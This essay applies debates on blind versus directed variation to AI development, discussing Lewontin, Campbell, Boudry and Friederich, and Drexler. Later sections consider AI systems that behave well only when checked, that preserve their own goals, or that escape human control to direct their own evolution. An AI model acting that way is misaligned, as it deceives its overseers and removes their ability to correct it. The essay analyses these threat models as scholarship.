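# Directed variation and engineering foresight in AI development

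## What blind, directed and Lamarckian change mean

Directed variation is change in which new variants are more likely than chance to move towards some target. In blind variation, new variants are no more likely to arise because they would succeed. Biologists have argued about directed and blind variation since the nineteenth century, and the standard view is that genetic mutation is blind. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because engineers change AI systems on purpose and AI systems themselves make some of the changes.

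Genetic mutation in bacteria is an example of blind change. When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA, and the copy sometimes contains an error. Causes include ultraviolet light and chemicals in the surroundings, but the error does not occur because it might help the bacterium. An engineer's work on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, is an example of directed change. She edits the training recipe so that the next model learns from more worked mathematics, because she expects that model to solve more problems.

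Two questions follow. The first is whether AI development is design rather than selection. Selection means that some variants are kept, copied or used more than others because of their traits, whoever or whatever does the sorting. The second is whether foresight, a designer's ability to predict a change's effects before trying it, removes selection pressure or shifts it to different traits. Selection pressure is the degree to which a trait affects how much people keep, copy or use a variant.

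People can change an AI system in several places. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, by gradient descent, which moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers a measured error. The training data and recipe determine what the model learns from and how. Code and prompts around the finished model can alter its behaviour without changing the weights. When a company chooses which version to release, it is selecting among existing variants rather than creating a new one. Later systems usually inherit weights, code, data or design from earlier ones, so they form a line of descent, or lineage.

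### Selection does not require blind variation

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population evolves.

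Lewontin deliberately left several conditions out of his three principles. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he allowed that offspring could resemble their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. He also did not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. The principles do not restrict where the differences come from either. A population of AI models could satisfy them, whether an engineer or an accident produced the differences, if the models differ, successors resemble their predecessors and some versions leave more successors than others.

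In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) reviewed several versions of the list and corrected the 1970 wording, which required fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation even if tallness is no longer an advantage by then. He did not add a requirement that variation be random. Darwinian evolution can occur on variation that is "adaptively 'directed'", he wrote, though selection may then explain less of the result than when variation is random.

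He assumes this more than he argues for it, and he notes that some authors disagree. One is Lewontin himself, who required variation to be random in a 1999 essay with Joseph Fracchia on whether culture evolves. If natural selection requires random variation, the engineer's edit falls outside it by definition, and nobody needs to look at how AI companies work. If it doesn't, one has to find out how much of the outcome the engineer's aim explains and how much the later sorting explains.

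### What "blind" means

Blind variation is easy to confuse with variation that has no cause, or with variation in which every outcome is equally likely. Mutation fits neither description. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, chemicals and radiation raise the rate, and a change in one direction can be more common than the change back. The philosopher of science Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, sets these confusions apart with a definition from Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that a gene mutates from form A to form a, let *v* be the probability of the reverse, and let *w* stand for fitness. Mutation is directed if

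- *u* > *v*, and
- *u* > *v* because *w*(a) > *w*(A).

A mutation is directed only if its usefulness helps to cause it. A useful mutation may be more common than its reverse for purely chemical reasons and still be blind.

On this definition, directedness comes in degrees. Kronfeldner describes the degree as coupling, the extent to which the factors that produce a variant also decide its success. Variation is blind when there is no coupling, and when coupling is total, every variant that appears is already the right one, so selection isn't needed. In between, some variants fail and selection still has to remove them. This explains how selection can work on partly directed variation, an argument that Godfrey-Smith left out.

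Until the 1940s, biologists did not know whether bacteria satisfy the definition. When a virus attacks a dense culture of bacteria, nearly all of them die, but a few survive and start colonies that stay resistant for generations. Many investigators believed that contact with the virus had induced the resistance. Others believed that a few resistant mutants were already present and that the virus only killed the rest. No one could check directly, because the only way to test a bacterium for resistance was to expose it to the virus.

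Luria and Delbrück described an indirect test in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). They grew many separate cultures, each from a small number of bacteria, exposed them all to the virus and counted the resistant colonies. The two hypotheses can predict the same average count but different amounts of variation between cultures.

If resistance arises in response to exposure, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, independently of its relatives. The counts should then follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events and has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean.

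Suppose instead that resistance arises by mutation while the culture is growing. A mutation in the last generation before exposure leaves one resistant cell, while one ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand, because every descendant inherits it. Early mutations are rarer because there are fewer cells to mutate. These two effects cancel, so each generation contributes the same number of resistant cells on average. Most cultures will have few or no resistant cells and a few will have an enormous number, so the variance across cultures should be far larger than the mean. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

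They first checked that their counting method did not itself create variation. Ten samples from a single culture gave between 13 and 26 resistant colonies, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, which is about what is expected from random sampling. In a series of twenty separate cultures, eleven samples gave no resistant colonies and one gave 107, with a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. In a larger series of 87 cultures, 29 had none and four had more than 200.

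The share of empty cultures also gives an estimate of the mutation rate. If mutations occur independently with an average of *m* per culture, the share with no mutation should be *e*^(−*m*). With 29 of the 87 cultures empty, *m* is 1.10. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, so the rate is roughly three mutations per billion bacteria per division.

Luria and Delbrück concluded that the resistance in their case came from a heritable change that occurs independently of the virus, but added that it remained to be seen whether this was the general rule. Later accounts often omit this caution. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, used computer simulations to refit the counts from the two largest series. They compared three models: mutation before exposure, mutation in response to exposure, and a mixture of the two. The response-only model clearly failed.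 The mixture did about as well as mutation before exposure, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. For one of the two series, neither gave a good fit. The 1943 counts therefore rule out the possibility that all the resistance arose in response to the virus, but not that some of it did.

### A biological case of directed change

Later work found such a response in bacteria, through a mechanism unknown in 1943. Roughly a third of sequenced bacterial and archaeal genomes (archaea are a second group of single-celled microbes) contain CRISPR-Cas, a defence against viruses and other invading DNA. When a virus enters, the cell can insert a short piece of the viral DNA at a particular place in its own genome. It later copies that piece into RNA, which guides a protein complex to find and cut matching viral DNA. Daughter cells inherit the insert and the resistance it provides.

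In *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Koonin and Wolf (2009) set three criteria for a fully Lamarckian mechanism, all of which CRISPR-Cas meets. Something in the environment must cause a heritable change, the change must affect the relevant genes specifically, and it must help the organism cope with whatever caused it.

The middle requirement is the one most often missing. John Cairns and coworkers grew bacteria with a broken gene for digesting lactose on a medium where lactose was the only food. Repairs to the gene became much more frequent, and the group speculated that lactose was directly causing the mutations needed to digest it. Further studies, some by Cairns himself, found that starvation raises the mutation rate but does not target the lactose gene, as Koonin and Wolf recount. Koonin and Wolf call change quasi-Lamarckian when the environment triggers it without directing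 it to particular genes. Such change is far more widespread than CRISPR-Cas.

CRISPR-Cas turned out to be a mixed case. Koonin and Wolf (2016), in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, report that in some versions of the system the cell takes up pieces of DNA at random, and the inserts match the virus only because cells with useful ones survive. Other versions seem to have specialised machinery that makes the uptake more specific. The outcomes look much the same, since in both cases a population that meets a virus soon carries the right insert. Telling directed variation from blind variation plus fast selection therefore requires looking at the variants before selection, including the ones that failed. The same caution applies to any record that preserves only successes, as published histories of AI models largely do.

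### Three senses of "Lamarckian"

People who call cultural or technological change Lamarckian may mean any of three things.

*Inheritance of acquired traits* means that an organism's descendants start with changes it acquired during its life. Taken literally, the phrase covers any such change, including injuries. Lamarckian inheritance, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and his followers understood it, covers only improvements. The idea did not originate with Lamarck, whose *Philosophie Zoologique* appeared in 1809. Koonin and Wolf describe it as folk wisdom in his day. Darwin accepted it too, as the essay *Darwin's goldmine is still open* points out, so it is a poor way to distinguish his views from Lamarck's.

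Variation is *directed towards need* when new traits tend to be the ones the organism needs in its circumstances. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* attributes a strong form of this view to Lamarck, in which all the individuals in a population change in similar ways and become better adapted together. Lewontin's first principle then fails, because there are no differences to select among when all individuals change alike.

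Lamarckian change can mean change through striving or intention, where the organism brings about the improvement by trying. Lamarck's own account is close to this but doesn't quite match it. He held that a changed environment changes an animal's needs, that new needs lead to new activities and habits, and that habits reshape the body. The animal's effort contributes to the change, but the animal does not plan its new form. Other writers use the term for a more deliberate process. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement*, a paper on the origins of mutation, illustrates Lamarckism with a single-celled organism that senses its surroundings and "cognizantly" produces a beneficial heritable change.

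Inheritance of acquired traits, direction towards need and intention do not always occur together. In the 1880s, August Weismann cut the tails off rodents to see whether their young would have shorter tails, and they did not. If they had, the young would have inherited an acquired trait that met no need and that no rodent had intended. Koonin and Wolf make the related objection that the experiment tested the inheritance of mutilations, whereas Lamarck had claimed only the inheritance of useful changes. CRISPR-Cas, where it works with high specificity, combines inheritance with direction towards need but involves no intention. An engineer who makes a model worse with an edit and then discards the model has acted with intention, but the edit met no need and was not passed on.

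So "AI development is Lamarckian" makes at least three claims: that engineers intend to improve their systems, that their changes tend to be improvements, and that later systems inherit what earlier ones gained. Evidence for one gives little support to the others. The first is obviously true, but the second and third are separate factual questions.

### Directed towards what?

Sober's definition of directed mutation fixes the target as fitness, the *w* in the formula. This suits biology, where nobody sets other goals, but not engineering. An engineer aims at a target that she or her employer has chosen, which may or may not be what makes a model succeed.

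*Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes two kinds of non-random cultural change. In convergent transformation, people who pass on an idea or a practice tend to alter it in some ways more than in others, but not necessarily in ways that help them. For example, a story may keep getting shorter as people retell it. In guided variation, a term from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, people improve what they have learned before passing it on, so the changes tend towards greater fitness. An observer who records only that the changes are not random cannot tell the two apart.

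Sober's definition needs a small amendment to cover such cases. *T* is how well a variant does on the target, and *w* is still how well it does under selection. Variation is directed towards the target if variants that score higher on *T* are more likely to appear *because* they score higher. *T* and *w* need not rank the variants in the same order.

Suppose the engineer's target is the score on a mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The benchmark is her evaluator, the test or person that determines which changes she keeps. Eight of her ten edits raise the score, compared with one or two if she had made changes at random, so her variation is strongly directed towards the benchmark. But suppose customers choose among models mainly by price. If her edits have no tendency to make the model cheaper or more expensive, they are as blind as mutations with respect to customers' choices.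 If they raise the score by making the model write longer answers that cost more, they reliably move it away from what customers favour, and they do so faster the better she is at raising the score.

In bacteria too, a change can hit its target without helping the organism's descendants survive. A CRISPR insert matches a virus that the cell has just met, but it helps the cell's descendants only if they meet a virus it matches. When the virus disappears from the surroundings, the matching insert soon deteriorates.

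The claim that variation in AI is directed is therefore incomplete without a named target and an account of how closely that target tracks the factors that determine which systems people keep, copy and use. If it tracks them poorly, an engineer could hit the target nearly every time and still leave selection plenty of variants to sort. Kronfeldner's limiting case, in which selection becomes superfluous, would require near-perfect aim at a target that coincides with success.

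## The view that engineers' foresight makes AI development design, not natural selection

A similar argument about human culture is decades older. Some researchers hold that ideas, tools and customs evolve much as species do, because people differ in what they know, learn from one another and adopt some practices more than others. Critics reply that biological evolution is blind, whereas people think ahead, so culture does not evolve in Darwin's sense. Mesoudi's *Foresight in cultural evolution* (2007) collects several statements of this argument to answer them. The anthropologist Hallpike contrasted mutation with social invention, which is "purposeful, responsive, and can be diffused". The sociologist Benton wrote that people act intentionally to bring about outcomes they anticipate. The psychologist Chater, reversing Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, called culture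 the work of "sighted watchmakers". Mesoudi also counts Robert Sternberg, who wrote against Darwinian theories of creativity, among the critics.

In short, the critics argue that culture does not evolve because evolution is blind and culture is not. This doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow that bats can't fly because birds fly with feathers and bats have none. The argument works only if evolution by selection requires blindness, and Lewontin's three principles contain no such requirement, even if Lewontin later added one.

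Mesoudi describes a better version of this argument. If foresight were so accurate that nearly every new idea worked the first time, people would keep almost all of them, and selection would have almost nothing to sort. A historian could then explain a tool from its maker's plans and wishes, without counting variants or asking which ones survived. Some psychologists add that people are capable of "mental time travel", or imagining a future situation in detail even if nothing like it has happened before. Natural selection can prepare organisms only for conditions that resemble past ones. Mesoudi grants that this is a real difference from biology and the most plausible of the critics' points.

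Mesoudi's main reply is that foresight is imperfect. A person who plans ahead has to guess at future circumstances, how other people will react and what she will want by then. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Mesoudi lists the radio, the steam engine and the computer as other inventions whose makers misjudged their future. He admits that researchers may pick such cases because they fit the argument, and he calls for a systematic count across the history of technology. The critics rely on anecdotes too. Until someone does the count, the evidence rules out near-perfect foresight but does not show how much sorting is left to selection.

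Mesoudi also argues that biology has some foresight. Rats that fall ill learn to avoid tastes and smells more readily than sights and sounds, a bias that natural selection favoured because food is the usual cause of illness. But a learning rat is more like an inventor than like a mutation. The example shows that blind selection can produce animals that predict, and it does not weaken the critics' contrast between mutation and invention.

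### More and less Darwinian processes

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) made a more careful case about AI in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. One possible reply is that AI systems don't undergo natural selection at all. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that because AI systems did not pass through natural selection, they had no need to evolve a survival instinct (quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry's 2025 popular summary of the paper).

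Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because companies offer different language models, later versions inherit from earlier ones, and some stay on the market while others disappear. But they object that these conditions are minimal, so very different processes can satisfy them.

They compare such processes using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's later work, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions measure features that a process can have to different degrees. One is how faithfully parents' traits are copied, another is how smoothly success changes with small changes in design, and a third is how far success depends on a variant's own traits rather than on luck. Typical cases of natural selection score high on all three. Empires are a marginal case because successful ones grow but don't have offspring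 in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. On this approach, the useful question is how closely AI development resembles the typical cases.

Boudry and Friederich find several differences between AI development and natural selection. Engineers borrow techniques from rival companies, so the family tree of AI systems becomes tangled. That alone doesn't set AI apart, since bacteria also exchange genes across lineages. AI can also change in large leaps, when a team replaces a whole design instead of adjusting the old one. They consider directedness the most important difference. Engineers partly understand their systems and can predict some effects of a change before trying it. Boudry and Friederich compare this to aircraft design, which advanced partly by trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics.

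An earlier paper by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, helps explain why foresight makes large leaps possible. As Futurismic's *Intelligent design* summarises it, an evolving organism has to keep working, and stay competitive, after each small uncoordinated change. If an improvement needs six parts to change together, and each change does harm on its own, evolution is very unlikely to produce it one part at a time. An engineer can plan all six changes and build only the finished version. Drexler concluded that natural selection could never have produced some of the things people design.

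Still, the size of a change does not determine how well aimed it is. Gradient descent is strongly directed, though it reduces error in small steps. A team that replaces a model's architecture on a hunch makes a large change with little foresight. Large changes in the history of AI are therefore weak evidence of engineers' foresight, unless one also knows how many such changes failed.

### Directed variation and guided selection

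Engineers can use foresight when they make a change, and people can use it when they decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich call this deliberate choice of versions the guidance of selection, and they hold that it has more influence than directed variation on what AI systems become. It differs from Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, which concerns how new variants arise.

Some crop breeders use ionising radiation to cause random mutations in plants, then keep the plants they like. The crop acquires traits the breeders wanted, even though the mutations were random. By contrast, a programmer writes every line of a computer virus on purpose, but nobody chooses which viruses will spread after their release. The ones that infect machines most effectively become common, whatever else their programmers intended.

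An argument that rests on directed variation alone is therefore weak, because the origin of variants does not determine which traits build up over many generations. Hallpike and Benton pointed out that people produce new variants on purpose, as AI engineers do. An engineer whose edits raise a benchmark score eight times out of ten is good at directing variation toward her target, *T*. Guided selection instead concerns success, *w*. Which of her models have successors depends on whoever decides what to release, fund and build on, and on the standards they use.

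For the same reason, evidence that engineers work mostly by trial and error would not refute Boudry and Friederich, who could answer that people still choose among the results. Their case depends on how much foresight goes into that choice, and on this point it is weaker than it looks.

Darwin separated methodical selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry uses unconscious selection to answer three researchers who later debated him in the journal PNAS. They had objected that many different people now copy and modify AI systems, with no central control. He replies that selection by many people is still not blind, since medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices.

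That is a fair point about blindness, but people can choose on purpose without foreseeing the long-term result. A medieval farmer who saved seed from his best plants did not foresee what the crop would become after three centuries. Someone who picks the cheapest chatbot today knows what she wants from it, but does not foresee how a million similar choices will shape the next model. If foresight is what makes AI development design, the people selecting have to anticipate the result as well as choose on purpose.

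### The label and the predicted traits

One objection to describing AI development as design instead of natural selection is that Lewontin's conditions would hold even if engineers planned every change and chose every survivor.

Boudry and Friederich accept this, and call the dispute over whether breeding counts as natural selection "merely verbal". They think the important difference is in the traits that guided and unguided selection produce. In the wild, staying alive and obtaining resources help an organism reproduce in almost any circumstances, so self-preservation evolves again and again. When people control reproduction, the traits they want spread, and these can be the opposite of self-preserving. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. On this account, Hendrycks uses a broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural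 selection, then mistakenly draws a conclusion that holds only for unguided selection.

The reply succeeds against an argument that switches from one definition to the other. It also makes the view more modest. The critics of cultural evolution denied that culture evolves by selection, whereas Boudry and Friederich say that AI does, and that the people doing the selecting change the outcome. They don't claim that the outcome will be safe. They call an AI system "domesticated" if people control its reproduction, meaning which systems get developed, copied and released. By that definition, a weapon that a military selects for lethality is domesticated. One can infer little about a particular system from their prediction until someone specifies what its selectors want.

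Foresight also covers only the traits that selectors can detect. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. They concede that engineers cannot see most of what happens inside a deep-learning system, and compare this with breeding before genetics. Boudry makes the same concession about future systems in *What Does AI Want?*, adding that dog breeders selected for outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

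The comparison supports their claim that ignorance of the mechanism doesn't make selection blind. But one of their own examples shows that such ignorance can lead to traits nobody wanted. Potato breeders, who controlled which plants reproduced, have sometimes produced poisonous varieties because a dormant gene became active again.

Deception raises a harder version of this problem. An AI system that understood how people choose among models might behave well only when it expected them to check. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides selfish motives must already have them, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also need selfishness to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a reasonable answer about the origin of selfishness, but it does less to show that selection remains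 guided. If evaluators can observe only whether a model appears obedient, they are selecting for apparent obedience, which a model can acquire without having any selfish motive to hide.

### Drexler's argument from what selection acts on

Drexler reached a similar view of AI, independently according to Boudry. His *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) focuses less on who selects than on what is selected. He argues that selection in biology acts on whole organisms. DNA passes from parent to offspring in an unbroken chain, so an organism that dies before reproducing passes on nothing. Self-preservation is therefore a precondition for every other trait.

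In AI development, by contrast, training selects weights that reduce error, and researchers select architectures, training procedures and data that produce useful systems. Neither criterion rewards an individual system for continuing to exist. A dead organism also contributes nothing further to its lineage, whereas training uses the error of a poor set of weights to adjust them, so even useless intermediate states help to produce better ones.

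Drexler calls the selection pressures on AI systems "real and consequential" and compares them to those of animal breeding, because people keep the systems that serve them well. His essay therefore gives little support to the claim that design has replaced selection, though it does support the claim that AI faces different selection pressures from organisms.

The contrast between organisms and components is less sharp than he first suggests. Companies also release, maintain and retire whole models, and Drexler himself includes the choice of systems for their usefulness among the things selection does. A model that users are reluctant to give up may last longer and have more successors, even though nobody trained it to preserve itself. In a note he lists several ways in which AI systems could still come to pursue goals or preserve themselves:

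- reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions in some environment
- training on text about people who pursue goals
- architectures that keep goals in place over time
- economic pressure on AI systems and the companies that run them.

He thinks these risks depend on particular design choices and conditions, which people can change. Whether they will want to is less clear. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about what happens in cases where people would want AI agents, systems that act with some independence.

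The danger that worries Drexler most does not require a survival drive. Social media companies tuned their algorithms to keep people engaged, and in his account the algorithms did what the companies selected them to do but also caused addiction and polarisation. The fact that people guided the selection therefore does not show that anyone foresaw or wanted the result.

### Whose aims guide the change?

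So far, people have done the selecting. Boudry and Friederich extend their argument to AI systems that improve themselves, a prospect they called speculative in 2024. If an advanced system decided which new features to develop, keep and remove, its own foresight would shape the process. They see no reason to expect this process to be more "blind" than selection by humans, and they add that a superintelligent system would hardly leave its own development to blind trial and error.

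The claim is plausible if the system can predict the effects of changes at least as well as human engineers can, but it leaves open whose purposes the system would serve. Three projects could each use AI to produce better AI for different purposes. A hospital could keep the versions that diagnose patients most accurately, a criminal gang could keep the versions that steal the most money, and an AI system that has taken over the choice could keep the versions most likely to preserve its own goals. None of these processes is blind, and all three might use the same methods.

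Boudry and Friederich's position allows for all three. In his later essay, Boudry says that when people with bad intentions select AI systems for offensive purposes, this is breeding, not blind selection. The paper likewise says that AI systems which escape human control could go on to plan their own evolution. Foresight would then remain, but people would no longer be selecting for obedience, which was the reason to expect obedient systems. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry sums up his view by saying that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Knowing that a process is non-blind does not settle either one.

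The claim about self-improving AI supports the narrower conclusion that if such a system became dangerous, blind natural selection would probably not be the cause. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes.

Drexler writes that when AI systems help to develop AI, the result is "an accelerating development process with no persistent self". Developers use a changing collection of tools to create, modify and discard models. No single system is redesigning itself, so no single system's aims could take over. If people set the standards at every stage, the aims remain theirs. But Drexler also notes that AI systems increasingly help to evaluate other AI systems. If developers use a model's evaluations to decide which successors to keep, its standards can influence later generations even if they discard the model.

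## The view that foresight is itself trial and error

Boudry and Friederich treat foresight as the main difference between AI development and blind evolution. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that foresight was itself a product of blind trials. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that people who seem to see a solution in advance are relying on what they learned from earlier trials, which they use to run further trials in their heads. If he was right, foresight can't replace selection, because it is a quick, low-effort form of selection.

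### Campbell's argument

Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), which defends Campbell's position, quotes eight writers who held some version of the idea before 1960. The economist W. Stanley Jevons thought that great minds probably make more errors than lesser ones because they make more guesses. The psychologist William James wrote that good ideas and absurd ones are "on an exact equality in respect of their origin". Cziko admits that none of the eight backed the idea with strong arguments or evidence.

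Campbell argued that when people first think of a solution to a new problem, they cannot know that it will work. If an engineer who solved a problem nobody had solved before had known the answer at the start, there would have been nothing to discover. Ideas produced without this knowledge are often wrong, so something has to weed out the wrong ones. In a sentence that Kronfeldner quotes, Campbell concluded that real gains must come from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". He applied this to every increase in knowledge and to every improvement in how well a living thing fits its surroundings.

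Cziko illustrates the point with a geometry puzzle from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference. How long is the diagonal between the other two corners? Drawing the second diagonal, from the centre to the circumference, makes the answer obvious. The second diagonal is a radius, and a rectangle's diagonals are equal, so the first is as long as the radius. Köhler asked why anyone would think of drawing that line before seeing what it would do, but he had no real answer. Cziko answers that the mind tries one way of looking at the figure after another until it recognises one that solves the problem. Knowledge of geometry limits what people try, but they can't know beforehand which attempt will succeed.

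This leaves out the important fact that experts make few stupid guesses. Campbell explained their skill with "vicarious selectors", which reject trials in place of something slower or more dangerous. Pain is a simple example. An animal that burns its nose stops approaching fires before they kill it, and it can feel such pain because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. The editors' preface to a 1997 issue of Evolution and Cognition in Campbell's memory describes trial-and-error learning the same way, with reward and punishment selecting an animal's behaviour in place of natural selection. The inherited bias of Mesoudi's rats also fits, since it shortens each rat's own search.

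Human knowledge works in the same way on Campbell's account. Someone who remembers that a certain kind of bridge collapsed can reject a similar plan without building it, so her memory replaces a second trial. An observer who sees only the bridges she builds will credit her with foresight. Campbell would agree that she has it, but would add that it consists of stored results from earlier trials.

### A wing tested in thought, in a tunnel and in flight

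The design of a wing shows how several such selectors can work together. Suppose that an engineer imagines 1,000 shapes over a few years, of which 100 would fly well if built, no better than if she had drawn shapes at random. She rejects most of them at once because they resemble wings that failed, but keeps 80 per cent of the good shapes and 20 per cent of the bad ones. She then tests models of these in a wind tunnel, where 90 per cent of the remaining good shapes and 10 per cent of the remaining bad ones pass. She builds and flies the shapes that pass.

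| Stage | Good wings | Bad wings | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes she imagines | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models she puts in the tunnel | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Wings she builds and flies | 72 | 18 | 80% |

Whether her variation is directed depends on the stage at which one counts the variants, as with CRISPR-Cas. Eight in ten wings work in the test flights, so someone who watched only those would be right to call the variation at that stage strongly directed. An observer who could watch her thoughts would also be right to say that her guesses were no better than chance and then went through two rounds of selection.

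The engineer learned which shapes to reject partly from earlier wind tunnel tests, and engineers trust the tunnel because its results have usually agreed with flights. Her judgement and the tunnel each stand in for a slower, more expensive test that shows when they are wrong. Principia Cybernetica, a website on cybernetics and philosophy, describes this arrangement as a nested hierarchy, in which a selector can itself vary and undergo selection. For example, engineers change the tunnel if its results stop matching flights.

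They can do this only if they notice the mismatch. Air flows differently over a small model than over a full-sized wing, so a tunnel test can rule out a shape that would have flown well. In the example, the engineer rejects 28 good wings through thought and tunnel tests, and no test flight will reveal the mistake because nobody builds those wings. The 18 bad wings that get through cost more, but the engineer finds out about them.

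A selector may also sort for something other than what its users want. Campbell made this point about science in his last paper, published in Evolution and Cognition after his death. He warned that scientific communities select ideas partly for reasons unrelated to their truth, because a community also has to keep itself going. An idea can thus survive many rounds of selection without becoming more accurate. Similarly, an engineer who has learned from benchmark scores will predict those scores better than she predicts sales.

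### Dennett's four kinds of creature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the idea to explain how creatures with foresight could evolve from creatures without it. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he describes four kinds of creature, which differ in how they test what they do:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour from birth, and natural selection tests it by killing some of them.
- Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
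- Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try an action in an inner model of the world, so that a bad idea can die in place of its owner.
- Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also take tools for thinking from their culture, including words.

The engineer is what Dennett calls a Gregorian creature, because she relies on tools she did not invent, such as aerodynamics and the wind tunnel. Dennett wanted to show that intelligent design by people requires no miracle. Explaining a clever machine by its clever designer leaves open how the designer became clever. His answer is that simpler, less intelligent processes of variation and selection built up the ability in steps.

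Dennett's account is a good answer to someone who thinks that foresight has no natural explanation. It is a weaker answer to Hallpike or Benton, who claimed only that inventors, unlike mutations, aim at results. Dennett agrees that a Popperian creature's first move is better than chance, because it has already rejected the worst options. This is directed variation, aimed at the creature's own success. He explains how directed variation arises but gives no reason to call it blind. Knowing how foresight arose also does little to show how accurate it is in a particular field today.

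### Simonton's scale of sightedness

Campbell's best-known successor, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, tried to make "blind" precise. According to Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, the dispute had lasted half a century because neither side had defined blindness or creativity. He describes an idea with three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the probability that the person comes up with the idea at the outset.
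- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness.

The idea's sightedness is *p* × *u* × *v*, and its blindness is 1 minus that product. An idea is fully sighted if the person was certain to think of it, it works, and she knew it would. Simonton defines creativity as (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea must be unlikely, useful and surprising.

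For example, an engineer's standard solution with *p* = 0.9, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.9 has a sightedness of 0.81 and a creativity of 0.01. An odd idea that happens to work, with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.1, has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81. If the odd idea turns out to be useless, *u* is 0, and so are its sightedness and creativity. Very blind ideas therefore include both brilliant and worthless ones. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015), a set of slides on the theory, states in its subtitle that blind solutions "Must Maximally Vary in Creativity". Since the person can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, she has to test them.

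Under both Simonton's scale and Sober's definition of directed mutation, a useful idea can be very probable without being directed. If someone is very likely to have the idea but has no inkling that it is useful, Simonton's *v* is 0 and the idea counts as blind. The two definitions differ when a bias works without the person's knowledge. An engineer may have habits that lead her towards good designs for reasons she has never noticed. Sober would call her variation directed if those designs come up more often because they are good, but Simonton's *v* would stay low.

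Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree, which lets him accept that expertise helps. The drawback is that his main conclusion, that creativity falls as sightedness rises, follows largely from his definitions. Raising *p* or *v* makes a useful idea more sighted and less creative by definition, regardless of how people actually think. The formulas state the thesis clearly, but they aren't evidence for it. Getting that evidence would require measuring how often people know that their new ideas will work.

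Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, puts every process of gradual improvement on a similar scale. Biological evolution is at the blind end, and learning is at the sighted end because a learner receives feedback about a target that already exists. Creative thought is in between. The brain predicts where a solution might lie, so its guesses are partly sighted even when the problem is new. Dietrich still calls culture an evolutionary system, but he reports broad agreement that variation and selection are partly coupled in culture, as Campbell's critics had argued.

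### Kronfeldner's critique

Kronfeldner argues that defenders and critics of the thesis already agree on the facts. Both accept that knowledge steers people towards good guesses and that many of these guesses fail. They disagree about whether to call such a process blind. Biologists call variation blind when it is *undirected* by Sober's definition, whereas Campbell came to call it blind when it is *unjustified*, meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a variant will succeed.

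Critics of this view say that creative thought is directed, and its defenders reply that a new idea is unjustified until it is tested. Both can be true. When the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, his idea was directed, because his knowledge of chemistry made him more likely to think of structures that fitted what chemists knew about benzene. It was also unjustified at first, because he did not know that it was correct until he had checked it. He used much of the same knowledge to think of the idea and to check it, whereas the process that produces mutations has no such link to the selection that tests them.

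One can defend Campbell by saying that coupling is only partial, so selection is still needed and creativity is a Darwinian process in a wide sense. Kronfeldner accepts this reasoning but thinks it makes the thesis trivial. The thesis then rules out only an inventor with perfect knowledge of the future and a mind that simply absorbs true theories from observation, and hardly anyone believes in either. James's claim that good and bad ideas are equal in origin was much more interesting, but defenders have given it up.

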